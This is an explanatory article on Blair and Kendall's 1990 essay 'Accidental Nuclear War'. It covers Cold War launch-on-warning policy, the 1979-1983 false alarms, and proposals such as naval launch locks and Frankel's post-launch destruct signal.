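# "Accidental Nuclear War" (1990) by Bruce Blair and Henry Kendall

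## The article, its authors and the meaning of accidental nuclear war

In December 1990 Scientific American published "Accidental Nuclear War", an article by the defense analyst Bruce G. Blair and the physicist Henry W. Kendall. It concerns nuclear war that no government sets out to start, whether it begins through error, unauthorized action or loss of control over the weapons. Blair and Kendall argued that the superpowers could make such a war much less likely by changing their arsenals and the procedures for handling them, according to the magazine's one-line summary, which appears on its web page for *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (1997). This account draws on descriptions of the article and on Blair and Kendall's other work.

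The Cold War was nearly over by 1990, but the United States and the Soviet Union still had missiles that could leave their silos within minutes of an order. Loaded American bombers also stood ready to take off at a few minutes' notice until September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush ordered them to stand down (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997).

### The two authors

In the early 1970s Blair was a launch officer at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, where he would have helped carry out an order to fire nuclear missiles. He worked in an underground bunker that controlled ten Minuteman II missiles and could take control of forty more. According to the Princeton School of Public and International Affairs' *Bruce G. Blair, Acclaimed Expert on the Risks of Nuclear War* (2020), the 24-hour shifts gave Blair ample time to wonder whether an order to fire might come by mistake. During the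 Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, the Nixon administration put those missiles on higher alert as a signal to Moscow. Blair later did support work for Looking Glass, the flying command post that could launch the missiles if the bunkers failed.

Blair then studied command and control, meaning the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which leaders direct nuclear forces. Between 1982 and 1985 he directed a review of the American system for the Office of Technology Assessment, a body that advised Congress on technical questions. The office sent the draft to the Pentagon for a secrecy check, and the Pentagon seized every copy. The physicist Frank von Hippel (2023), in *Bruce Blair*, a memorial lecture, joked that the seizure publicized Blair's doctoral thesis on the same subject. Because of the seizure, nobody outside the government can check what may have been the fullest statement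 of Blair's case. Blair continued the work at the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington. The National Security Archive (2019), a private group that collects declassified records, calls him the most persistent and well-informed critic of firing on warning.

Kendall was a physicist who shared the 1990 Nobel Prize with Jerome Friedman and Richard Taylor for experiments showing that protons and neutrons contain pointlike particles called quarks. In the 1960s he advised the Defense Department as a member of the Jason group, a panel of scientists, but by 1969 he had decided that he could do more from outside. According to Bjorken, Friedman and colleagues in *Henry Way Kendall* (2009), he helped found the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and chaired it from 1974 until his death in 1999. His first big public fight was over civilian reactors. At hearings in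 1971 he questioned whether nuclear power plants' emergency cooling systems would work, and his testimony anticipated some of what went wrong at Three Mile Island eight years later. Kendall's two decades of work on how complicated safety systems fail complemented Blair's inside knowledge of the missile force. The two had already worked together on a 1988 book, *Crisis Stability and Nuclear War*.

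### From the sensor to the silo

In *The Command and Control of Nuclear War*, published in the same magazine five years earlier, the physicist Ashton Carter (1985) had explained the American system. Before a launch in response to an attack, infrared sensors on satellites detect the hot exhaust of rising missiles, and radars on the ground later detect the approaching warheads. Officers at NORAD, the North American aerospace defense command, receive the data and judge whether the warning is real.

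According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, written a quarter of a century after the Cold War, satellites need up to three minutes to detect a launch, and officers then have three or four minutes to assess it. Senior commanders confer and brief the president on the options in a minute or less. A missile takes about thirty minutes to travel from Russia to the United States, and the order still has to reach the crews, so the president has at most twelve minutes to decide, and probably fewer. By Carter's figures, a missile launched from a submarine just off the coast could land within ten minutes, which may leave the president no time to decide.

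To order a nuclear strike, a president uses codes from a card nicknamed the "biscuit", which Blair discussed in an interview for BloombergQuint's *Trump and the Nuclear Football* (2017). The order goes out as an Emergency Action Message, or "go code", a short encrypted message in a fixed format. It travels by telephone lines, satellites and relay aircraft at the same time, because any of these routes could fail. Submerged submarines can receive only certain radio frequencies, so a plane trailing an antenna several miles long repeats the message for them.

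Missile crews keep launch authorization codes in a safe. Minuteman officers work in pairs, with five pairs to a squadron of fifty missiles, and each pair in effect casts a vote on whether to launch. Blair (2014), in *MAD Fiction*, a review of Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, explained that a single vote can fire the whole squadron, but only if no surviving crew vetoes it before a timer of at least thirty minutes runs out. After a normal order, the missiles leave within a couple of minutes, and nobody can recall them.

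Carter noted that the military must satisfy two demands at once. "Negative control" requires that nobody shoot until told to, and "positive control" requires that everybody respond reliably to an authentic order. Much of what makes a force quick to obey also makes it easier to trigger wrongly.

Two safeguards serve negative control. The first is a rule that two people, both qualified in the same specialty, must carry out every task involving a nuclear weapon. The second is the permissive action link, a lock that physically prevents those who hold a weapon from using it without a code sent by higher command. The go code, by contrast, lets a crew recognize a genuine order. In 1990 the Navy's submarine missiles had no such external lock.

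### Launch on warning

The schedule is tight mainly to allow launch on warning, which means firing in retaliation after sensors detect incoming missiles but before any warhead has exploded. American officials often say "launch under attack" instead. The National Security Archive notes that the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two phrases identically during the Cold War.

By the late 1970s the Pentagon had concluded that Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to destroy a large part of the Minuteman force in its silos. The United States could avoid this loss by launching the missiles before the Soviet warheads arrived. As early as 1970, Harold Brown, who later became defense secretary, also thought the Soviets would have less reason to attack if they expected to hit empty silos. But William Odom, an Army officer on the White House staff, urged in 1979 that the option be dropped from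 the war plan. He did not trust the warning systems to establish that the missile fields were under attack, and he pointed out that the American missiles would themselves be flying toward empty silos.

Odom lost, and the Reagan administration's directive on the matter was a compromise under which the United States would not irrevocably "rely on" launch on warning but would leave Moscow unsure of its plans. Blair thought the president's freedom to wait, which the directive preserved on paper, was close to fiction. He wrote that planners at Strategic Air Command had made quick firing so necessary to destroying their main targets that they had in effect removed the option of riding out an attack. General George Lee Butler, the last head of that command, said the system "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch". Butler was hardly neutral, since he later favored taking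 missiles off alert, but he had run the system, and his account is better evidence about practice than the wording of a directive.

### Three ways a missile could fly

People in this field use "accidental" loosely. The Union of Concerned Scientists distinguishes three events, which is useful because a measure that prevents one may do nothing to prevent another.

A mistaken launch is one that the national leadership properly orders in response to a false warning. In the summer of 1980, a faulty component at NORAD's command post generated signals of a Soviet attack. Nobody believed them, but if a president had and ordered a launch, the officers who carried it out would all have been obeying a lawful command.

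An unauthorized launch is a deliberate launch without a valid order from the national leadership. In the best-known case, from Peter Bryant's novel *Red Alert*, an American bomber general who is convinced that war is coming anyway tries to start it on terms that favor his own side. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) judged the novel more thoughtful than any nonfiction then available on how a war might begin.

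An accidental launch is one that nobody intended, caused by a technical or system error. Blair and colleagues reported that in the 1990s critical electronic devices and computers in Russia's nuclear control system sometimes switched to combat mode for no apparent reason. If such a fault had fired a missile, the launch would have been accidental in this strict sense.

None of these has ever happened. A permissive action link may well stop the general in the novel, but it can't prevent a mistaken launch, because leaders who believe a false warning will send the unlocking code themselves. Better sensors help against false warnings but not against a rogue commander.

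Predelegation gives military commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, which makes it harder to distinguish a mistaken launch from an unauthorized one. A general who fires because communications with Washington have failed may be following a valid instruction and still be wrong about what has happened. Blair wrote that President Kennedy's advisers thought the arrangements they inherited from Eisenhower were likely to lead to an unauthorized launch.

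### When a single weapon explodes

A nuclear weapon can also detonate by accident without being launched. In 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two nuclear bombs. Several safety devices failed, but neither bomb detonated. In 1980 a maintenance worker at a Titan II silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a tool, which punctured the missile's fuel tank. The resulting explosion threw the nine-megaton warhead out of the silo.

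Congress asked three physicists to examine this danger in 1990. Sidney Drell of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center led the panel, and its other members were John Foster and Charles Townes. Their findings came out as the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) in the same month as Blair and Kendall's article. The panel concentrated on safety, meaning the prevention of unintended detonations and radioactive leaks. It distinguished safety from security, which concerns physical access to weapons, and from control, which concerns unauthorized use.

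The panel found that no accident had ever produced a nuclear yield, but that some of the hardware was deficient. The official standard, set in 1968, allowed a warhead at most a one-in-a-million chance of a premature nuclear detonation in any accident. Engineers tried to meet it with two "strong links", switches that keep stray electricity away from the firing circuit. Tests gave confidence that each switch would fail less than once in a thousand times, so if they fail independently, both would fail less than once in a million. A "weak link" adds protection by breaking in a fire before the switches fail. At the start of 1990, only about half of the stockpile had this system, and only a quarter had the newer chemical explosive that resists going off in a crash. Three-dimensional computer models had also just shown that the risk of an unintended nuclear detonation was greater for some warheads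 than anyone had estimated. The panel conceded that nobody could confirm odds as low as one in a million by measurement for every contingency.

A detonation in Arkansas would have been a catastrophe but not, by itself, a war. It could have led to one if someone in Washington had mistaken it for the first warhead of a Soviet attack.

### Accidents and decisions

Thirty years earlier, Schelling had made that step the center of the problem. He thought the phrase "accidental war" was misleading: "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." An accident may trigger the decision, but someone still has to make it, and Schelling wanted to know why anyone would do so in a hurry.

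He answered that acting quickly makes sense only if striking first brings a large advantage or waiting brings a large penalty. A leader who loses nothing by waiting an hour can find out whether the blip was a meteor, but one whose missiles will be destroyed in fifteen minutes can't. The other side knows this and has reason to move early too, so each side comes to fear that the other will strike out of fear. Ordinary deterrence does not fully cover this case, because a government in such a crisis no longer sees peace as an option and compares the war it might start with the worse war it expects to suffer if it waits.

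Schelling therefore distinguished forces prone to accidents from forces prone to accidental war. Bombers that circle with live weapons aboard will occasionally crash, but they are safe from surprise attack, so their owner can wait out an ambiguous alarm. The United States kept armed bombers in the air from 1961 and stopped in 1968, after one crashed at Thule in Greenland and scattered plutonium. It then relied on bombers parked on runways, ready to take off on warning. This made accidents with the weapons rarer but made the force more dependent on its alarms, which is close to the trade-off Schelling had warned about.

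His point fits mistaken launch best, since that kind of accident consists entirely of a leader's decision. It fits the other kinds less well, because a technical fault or a mutinous crew can launch a missile and kill people without any national leader deciding to do so. Preventing those launches requires locks and sound engineering. Even so, what happens next depends on whether the country that was hit believes that more missiles are coming and that it will lose its own if it waits.

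Preventing accidental war therefore means working on the decision as well as the fault. Schelling's suggestions included forces that could survive an attack without relying on warning, and prior arrangements that would let each government quickly convince the other that an accident was only an accident. He argued that having fewer weapons would not necessarily help, because a small, exposed arsenal might have fewer accidents but still leave its owner too nervous to wait.

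## How false warnings, unauthorized use and command failures could start a war

The magazine's one-line summary of the 1990 article covers its remedies but not the causes of the danger. Blair (1993) examined those causes in his book *The logic of accidental nuclear war*. He argued that both superpowers' command systems were highly vulnerable to attack, and that both countries had come to depend on launch on warning and on sensors of questionable reliability, and tended to delegate launch authority. He thought most people underestimated the risk that a crisis would get out of control without anyone choosing war.

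### The alarms of 1979 and 1980

American warning officers dealt with ambiguous signals every day. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a 1980 report by Senators Hart and Goldwater, describes three levels of emergency conference call. In a missile display conference, duty officers looked at a puzzling signal. If NORAD's commander thought the threat might be real, a threat assessment conference brought in people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference brought in the president. In 1979 officers held 1,544 routine display conferences and another 78 about signals that might have meant an attack on North America. Four signals in 1979 and 1980 reached the second level, and no signal had ever reached the third.

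The first of the four came on October 3, 1979, when a radar at Mount Hebo registered a spent rocket falling out of orbit as a submarine-launched missile. At four in the morning, the Pentagon telephoned William Odom, the White House officer who had opposed launch on warning. Odom called the experience "chilling" and said it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

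Five weeks later, on November 9, NORAD's computers displayed a test scenario of a mass Soviet attack as if it were live. Harold Brown, by then defense secretary, explained the episode to President Jimmy Carter in a memorandum that Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*. NORAD's screens showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching, but the radars were working normally and had detected none. Officers elsewhere noticed such discrepancies within a minute and judged the alarm false in less than six. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's all-clear at eight minutes. By then, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard.

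Accounts differ on how far the alert went. The arms-control advocate Daryl Kimball (2019) writes that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert, whereas Brown told the president that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Brown's version is more likely. He had a motive to reassure the president, but he was writing in secret, within two weeks of the incident, and the president could order an inquiry.

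It is not clear that a technician loaded the wrong tape, as the usual story has it. NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger (1980), reported after four months of tests that investigators could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person or a computer had caused it. Brown had already assured the president that a ban on connecting the test computer without warning had eliminated any chance of a repeat.

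A different fault, in a 46-cent computer chip, caused false warnings in the spring of 1980. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message in the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. On May 28, this lasted six seconds. At 2:26 a.m. on June 3, screens at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine missiles, and the count soon jumped to 200. In under two minutes, the command ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. NORAD's own screens showed no missiles because their data took another route, and its officers had no display of what their computer was sending out. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), the conference about the warning ended 32 minutes after the first false reading, longer than a missile takes to fly from the Soviet Union.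 Officers had stopped believing the data well before then because no sensor had detected a launch and the numbers followed no sensible pattern. The fault came back on June 6, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war, because trained people had corrected the machine. They also asked whether the same people would have recognized a real attack if stray data had preceded it, a worry Brown shared. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less impressed by the human safeguards. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), he argued that officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape when the real fault lay in the system's design, and that the outcome might have been worse if Soviet missile tests or a political crisis had coincided with the alarm. The two judgments are compatible,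 since the officers did well in 1980 but had the advantages of peacetime and working sensors to consult.

Robert Gates, a former member of the White House staff, wrote that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report some 250 incoming missiles, then called back to raise the figure to 2,200. By his account, Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The date of this famous episode is uncertain, since the National Security Archive placed it in November 1979 but Kimball dates it to June 3, 1980.

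### The Soviet alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Relations between the two countries were very bad. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner earlier that month, and the United States was due to deploy missiles in West Germany that could reach the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the satellite command center near Moscow, had to say whether the attack was real.

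Petrov reasoned that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, and he knew that the system was new and flawed. Ground radars had found nothing, although they could not detect missiles beyond the horizon. He decided in less than five minutes that the alarm was false, but an alert had already gone automatically to the general staff, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. Petrov later told the Sun Journal that he was "not even close to 100 percent" sure. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds above Minuteman silos in Montana.

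Pavel Podvig, who runs the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), rejects the common claim that Petrov saved the world. He argues that the Soviet Union did not plan to launch on warning and had organized its forces to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. If he is right, a wrong report from Petrov would not automatically have led to a launch. Blair, however, thought that launch on warning became central to Soviet planning as the sensors improved. The National Security Archive (2019) notes that the Soviet side of this history is largely undocumented, so nobody can settle how close the alarm came to causing a launch.

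### How much an alarm proves

The chance that an alarm is real depends on how likely an attack was before it sounded. Suppose, with invented figures, that a warning system catches every attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and that the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million. In a million ordinary days there would be about one real attack and 1,000 false alarms, so an alarm has only about a 0.1% chance of being real.

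If the chance of an attack rises to one in 1,000 per day during a crisis, a million such days would include about 1,000 attacks and 999 false alarms. An alarm from the same sensor would then be real about half the time. In general, if *p* is the chance of an attack that day and *f* is the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is *p* / (*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If a second sensor is just as good and its errors are independent of the first's, both will give a false alarm on the same day only once in a million days.

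| | Ordinary day | Crisis day |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of attack before any alarm | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that an alarm from one sensor is real, before checking the other | about 0.1% | about 50% |
| Chance that an alarm from both sensors is real | about 50% | about 99.9% |

If the second sensor detects nothing, and it would detect any real attack, the alarm is false. American officers used this reasoning in 1979 and 1980, and it is why the warning system combines heat-sensing satellites with radars. The benefit disappears if the sources share a fault. On June 3 the Pentagon's screens eventually showed missiles as well, but the data came from the same NORAD computer. The five missiles reported to Petrov also had a single cause, because the system repeatedly mistook sunlight for a launch.

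NORAD's rules made a crisis even more dangerous. Blair found that NORAD gave satellites, radars and strategic intelligence equal weight, and could issue a "high-confidence" report of an attack if any two indicated one. In a crisis, intelligence would already point to war, so a false alarm from one sensor could trigger such a report. It is reasonable to take an alarm more seriously in a crisis, but in the invented example above, a sensor alarm combined with such intelligence is right only about half the time. That is weak grounds for a high-confidence report to a president who has a few minutes to decide.

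Satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of missiles from the Soviet Union, but missiles from a nearby submarine might leave no time at all. The six or eight minutes that officers needed in November 1979 would have fit within the satellite warning time but would have been far too long if the missiles had come from a nearby submarine.

### Unauthorized use

Blair thought that the Soviet Union generally kept tighter control over its nuclear forces than the United States did. The main American defense against a rogue officer was the two-person rule. A second officer, like a second sensor, adds less protection if both can fail for the same reason. If each officer in a pair had one chance in 10,000 of attempting a launch in a given year (another invented figure), and the chances were independent, the chance of both trying in the same year would be one in 100 million. But the chances are not independent,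 because the two officers work the same shifts and hear the same news, and one may persuade or threaten the other. On the Minuteman force, other crews can also veto a launch, which helps if they are alive and paying attention.

The Defense Department's Personnel Reliability Program is meant to keep unreliable people out of such pairs. It screens people before they receive nuclear duties and removes those whose health, drinking, drug use or behavior raises doubts. The program depends on colleagues and supervisors to notice and report trouble. It is much less likely to catch a sober, respected officer who, like the general in *Red Alert*, has concluded that his country must strike first. A general also has few supervisors close by to notice a problem.

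Neither measure helps much when everyone makes the same mistake. In 2007 the Air Force flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from Minot to Barksdale by mistake. Nobody tried to use them, but people who lose track of warheads can also misjudge their safeguards. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Air Force hurried its first Minuteman missiles into service at Malmstrom, and Air Force Secretary Eugene Zuckert told President Kennedy that special safety arrangements meant a launch would take hours. According to the National Security Archive, the missiles could have been launched immediately.

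### Fear of losing the leadership

A government can retaliate only if someone is alive to give the order and can transmit it. Hart and Goldwater warned that missiles from Soviet submarines could destroy a large part of the ground-based sensors and command posts, making the short time before then precious. A leader who expects to be killed or cut off within minutes has a reason to act before that happens.

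Predelegation reduces that pressure by letting someone else fire later. As Blair described the American instructions, commanders could fire only after an attack was confirmed, but did not have to wait for massive destruction. With predelegation, an enemy can no longer hope to prevent retaliation by killing the president, but more people can start a war by mistake.

Early launch deals with the same fear by firing the missiles while the president can still command them. Strategic Air Command's planners worried in 1968 that Soviet submarines would explode warheads above the silos to keep the Minuteman missiles from launching. They called firing on warning "the best military answer", though they admitted it was politically unacceptable. The fear also changed how officers interpreted a loss of data. Blair found that in a crisis NORAD would treat a sensor's unexplained failure as a sign of attack,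 since saboteurs might have caused it.

The Soviet Union went further and partly automated its retaliation. In the 1980s it developed Perimeter, a system for retaliating if an American strike killed the leaders. If the system detected nuclear explosions and had lost contact with the political and military leadership, a few officers in a deep bunker could fire special rockets that would transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos. Blair was uneasy that so few people, with so much automation, held this power. Perimeter did allow Soviet leaders who trusted it to wait out a doubtful alarm, because their deaths would no longer prevent retaliation. But it also increased the danger that false readings and a communications failure would together start a war that no leader had ordered.

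### The argument over launch on warning

Others shared Brown's view that the prospect of hitting empty silos would deter a Soviet attack. Frank Perez, a State Department intelligence official, made the same case in a paper in the early 1970s, though he stopped short of advocating launch on warning. He added that a president could limit the killing by replying with 200 to 300 missiles aimed at military targets away from cities. Analysts at RAND, a research organization that advised the Air Force, wanted the United States to be able to launch early but not to announce that it would. On this argument, Soviet uncertainty about whether the United States would launch early is enough to deter an attack, so the president never has to fire on a warning.

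Critics doubted that the ability to launch on warning would stay in reserve. Blair recalled practicing it a hundred times as a young officer, when American officials still said it should be avoided. Paul Nitze, a hawkish veteran official, said it would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, which is when a president would be most likely to use it. K. Wayne Smith of the White House staff said it might push either side to act hastily. A Carter administration paper stated that a president could decide within a few minutes but that policy should not force him to.

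Submarines hidden at sea also deterred a first strike, because Soviet missiles could not destroy them and they could threaten Soviet cities whatever happened to the silos. Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Kennedy, reportedly said that he would sooner build 10,000 Minutemen, so that enough survived an attack, than launch on warning. Supporters of launch on warning could answer that submarine missiles were then less suited to hitting hardened military targets. That is a reason to want the Minutemen to survive, but it shows only that launch on warning had some value beyond the submarines' deterrent. The critics have the stronger argument, because the added deterrence was modest and a mistake would have meant a full nuclear war.

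### Testing the danger against the record

No such war has happened, which might suggest that the critics exaggerate the danger. The most careful public attempt to quantify it, *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013), estimates the yearly chance that the United States or Russia would launch missiles in the mistaken belief that the other had attacked.

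The researchers used a fault tree, an engineering diagram that shows how combinations of smaller failures could produce a disaster. For a mistaken launch, a false alarm has to occur, officers have to pass it up to the national leader, and the leader has to decide to fire. Multiplying the yearly rate of alarms by the chances of the later steps gives the rate for one path, and adding the paths gives the total. The alarm rates came from American figures for 1977 to 1983. Because many of the inputs were uncertain, the researchers gave each a range and ran the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn from those ranges.

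The median estimate was 0.9% a year and the mean 2%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. These figures assume that leaders might believe a false alarm even in calm times. If they would believe one only during a crisis, the median falls to 0.3% and the range is 0.001% to 5%. Using a different method, the engineer Martin Hellman had estimated the yearly chance that deterrence fails for any reason at around 1%.

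The absence of an accidental nuclear war so far is compatible with a serious yearly risk as well as a tiny one. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without a mistaken launch, from 1975 to 2012, are enough to reject yearly risks above about 8% at the usual 95% standard, but not lower ones. If the risk were a constant 0.02% a year, the chance of getting through 37 years without a mistaken launch would be over 99%. It would be about 72% at a yearly risk of 0.9%, and about 47% at 2%.

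The weakest part of the model is its estimate of how likely a leader is to retaliate after a false alarm. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one false alarm that had led a leader to consider immediate retaliation, the Norwegian rocket incident of 1995, and he did not order a strike. For events that have never happened, they began by treating every probability from zero to one as equally likely and then adjusted for the cases on record. With one case and no strike, this method gives an average chance of one in three that a leader would order one. Few people who have studied presidents would accept that figure for a time without a crisis, and the researchers warned that their method could overestimate such probabilities.

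Other assumptions are doubtful too. The alarm data were three decades old because NORAD had stopped publishing them. The model also treats Russian warning and launch procedures as roughly equivalent to American ones. If Podvig is right about Soviet plans, this assumption overstates the Soviet share of the danger during the Cold War. The model treats crises and false alarms as unrelated, although a crisis may produce confusing signals. It also leaves out many possible failures, which would make the true risk higher than the model's estimate.

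The comparisons between cases are more useful than the totals. When Barrett and colleagues assumed that both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk fell from 0.9% to 0.3% a year, because leaders had longer to find out that an alarm was false. The size of that drop depends on the same uncertain inputs, but more time to check alarms would lower the risk whatever their values.

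## Locks, in-flight destruction and slower launch procedures

The magazine's one-line summary of the changes Blair and Kendall proposed to arsenals and procedures doesn't mention any specific device or rule. Specialists in 1990 were debating coded locks for the Navy's nuclear weapons and equipment that would let a country destroy its own missile after launch. They were also debating changes to orders and routines so that leaders would no longer have to decide within minutes whether to launch.

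### Why the Navy had no locks

The United States first used coded locks in Europe, where allied pilots flew aircraft armed with American bombs. Admiral Holland, a former director of nuclear warfare on the Navy staff, described the early routine in the Naval Submarine League's *On Crimson Tide*. An allied crew could arm its bomb only with a number from an American unit at the base, which received the number only after higher command had authorized the weapon's use. The Air Force later put locks on its Minuteman missiles. According to Holland, it did so on its own initiative because it had cut the launch crew from four people on the older Titan missile to two on the Minuteman.

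Neither reason applied at sea, where no foreign crews handled the Navy's weapons and a submarine launch took far more than two people. John Weinstein, then a Navy Department official, described the safeguards in an article for the Naval Submarine League. The captain, the executive officer and a separate two-person team each had to check that a launch order was genuine. Different officers kept the keys to the fire-control system, the launchers and the firing circuit, and the captain could stop the launch at any point.

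Holland thought this was enough, and that critics undervalued the selection and training of crews. But submarine officers, like a pair of Minuteman officers, can all make the same mistake. Most of the crew would have had to trust those who had read the message and agreed that it was genuine. With a lock, nobody aboard would have the code, so even the whole crew together could not fire.

A more serious objection was that war might cut off a submarine's communications. If the code never arrived, a lock would keep an intact submarine from launching its missiles, and submarines were the part of the arsenal most likely to survive an attack. The U.S. Naval Institute (1988) published an estimate that about 13 Trident submarines would be at sea at any time by the end of the century, so each one that lost contact would reduce that force by about a thirteenth.

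However, a submarine that received no order was not supposed to fire. Weinstein quoted a 1984 Navy memorandum that forbade captains to launch without specific authorization from the president or a successor. The code for the lock can come in the same message as the order. Weinstein also insisted that an order from Washington would get through, and that contact with submarines on alert had been virtually unbroken for two decades. That is a good defense of the Navy's communications, but it weakens the case against locks. Losing contact would be a strong objection to locks only if captains had been authorized in advance to fire when cut off, which the Navy denied. The remaining objection is that the lock itself might jam.

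The Air Force seems to have had the same worry about codes not arriving. Blair said that Strategic Air Command set the Minuteman unlocking code to eight zeros, and that crews' checklists included a step to confirm this setting until 1977. If he was right, the crews knew the code. The Air Force later told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman.

Holland suspected that people who kept pressing for more controls really wanted nuclear disarmament, and remarked that the most eloquent critics had served with Air Force weapons. Blair fits that description. But the physicist Sherman Frankel reported in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990) that two former defense secretaries, Harold Brown and Robert McNamara, also favored locks on naval weapons.

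According to War on the Rocks, technicians unlock the permissive action links inside silo and submarine warheads before mounting the warheads on missiles. Those links protect against theft during storage and transport, but the Navy needed a lock on the launch system to stop a crew from firing without an order.

### Frankel's destruct signal

Frankel's own proposal would take effect after a launch. During missile tests, a safety officer can blow up a missile that strays, as an officer did with the space shuttle Challenger's boosters in 1986. Missiles with nuclear warheads had no such equipment. Frankel, who thanked Blair for discussions, proposed giving them a receiver that would trigger their destruction when it picked up the right code. The physicist Richard Garwin had discussed such systems in 1979, but Frankel worked out how a complete one might operate.

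Frankel argued that the superpowers had already promised something similar. Article 2 of their 1971 Accidents Agreement requires a country whose nuclear weapon is involved in an accident to make every effort to "render harmless or destroy such weapon without its causing damage". Frankel searched archives and questioned contractors and former officials, but found no official American study of how to do this to a missile in flight. The wording doesn't clearly oblige either country to install new equipment, since a government could say it had done all it could with the equipment it had. Without new equipment, though, the promise has little practical effect once a missile has left its silo.

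The system would first have to detect the launch. Sensors at the silos or circuits in the launch control center could report the launch of a land-based missile, and the satellites used to detect Soviet launches could also detect American ones. Cruise missiles give off too little heat for satellites to detect, so Frankel suggested that each carry a small transmitter to signal its launch, after a delay if necessary to avoid revealing where it came from.

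In Frankel's scheme, whoever had the authority to order a launch would then decide whether the launch was valid. At lower levels, separate people would control firing a missile and destroying it, so a rogue crew could not also block the signal. If the president delegated launch authority to a commander, the commander would also get the authority to destroy missiles.

The signal itself would travel through satellites, because the missile would soon be beyond the horizon. To find the transmitter power needed, Frankel assumed that a satellite would broadcast 50 different codes of 32 bits, six times each. That makes 9,600 bits. If the satellite had ten minutes but transmitted for only a tenth of that time, it would have to send 160 bits per second. The power required is

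*P* = 100 × *kTB* × 4π*R*² / (*GA*)

Here *kTB* is the receiver's background noise, which is Boltzmann's constant times a temperature of 300 kelvin times the bandwidth of 160 per second. *R* is the distance, which Frankel took as 42,000 kilometers. *G* is 158, the factor by which the satellite's dish concentrates its beam on the Earth, and *A* is the receiving antenna's effective area, about eight square centimeters. The factor of 100 makes the signal ten times stronger than the noise and allows another factor of ten for losses. The satellite would need to transmit about 12 watts, roughly the power of an LED light bulb. The main expense would be launching the satellites and rebuilding the warheads' casings to hold an antenna and receiver.

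The missile would be easiest to destroy while its engines were still burning, with the kind of explosives already used in tests. But the engines might stop before anyone had decided what to do, so Frankel wanted to be able to destroy the warheads later, in space. Disarming them would be cheaper, but the country in their path would still see them coming and might retaliate. The launching country would have to tell that country at once where the missile was and where it was heading, so that its radars could watch the destruction.

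Even then, a suspicious government might think that the launching country had staged a conventional explosion and that the warhead was still on its way. Frankel's most convincing proof was to set off the warhead at very low yield, high above the Earth, where satellites could detect the X-rays. This is the least attractive part of the design, because a government that had just seen an unexplained launch might mistake the explosion for the kind of high-altitude attack that Strategic Air Command's planners had feared in 1968. The low yield and great height would limit the damage, but the other side would have to know in advance what the explosion meant.

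### Could an enemy use the codes?

A destruct signal would be a disaster for its owner if an enemy could send it during a real war. Guessing the code is the easier danger to guard against. A 32-bit code is a string of 32 ones and zeros, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible codes. A computer could broadcast all of them quickly, but the receiver could stop accepting codes after a fixed number of attempts. If the limit were 100, an enemy would have about a one in 43 million chance of guessing the code. Even if the enemy made 100 guesses against each of 1,000 missiles with separate codes, the chance of destroying any of them would be about one in 43,000.

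The owner would also have to change the codes periodically without letting anyone intercept the new ones. Frankel's method was to combine each new code with a secret random key held at both ends, writing 1 where the digits match and 0 where they differ. The code 011010 and the key 110110 give 010011, which is useless to an eavesdropper. The control center combines this number with the same key to recover 011010.

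Theft is harder to rule out. A spy at one missile field could compromise only that field's codes, but a spy at a national command center might get many more. Frankel suggested storing the codes in separate places and splitting each one between centers, so that no single theft would yield a whole code. McGeorge Bundy, formerly President Kennedy's national security adviser, told Frankel that this might not be enough because "the President would want to be told that there is no risk."

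Frankel proposed a second code, the disable code, which would permanently switch off a missile's destruct receiver. Leaders would send it once they had irrevocably decided on war, making a stolen destruct code useless. They could keep the disable codes to themselves even if they delegated launch authority, so that a rogue commander could not use one to protect a missile.

The weakness is that leaders cannot send the disable code if they want to be able to recall their missiles. Frankel acknowledged that they would have to withhold it after a launch on warning. The missiles would then be vulnerable to stolen codes until the leaders decided whether to recall them.

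### Twenty more minutes

Frankel thought a destruct system would give leaders about 20 more minutes to judge a warning, because they could fire their land-based missiles and still destroy them in flight if the alarm proved false. The system would also make the threat to launch on warning more believable, since an enemy might otherwise doubt that a president would act on a few minutes' evidence.

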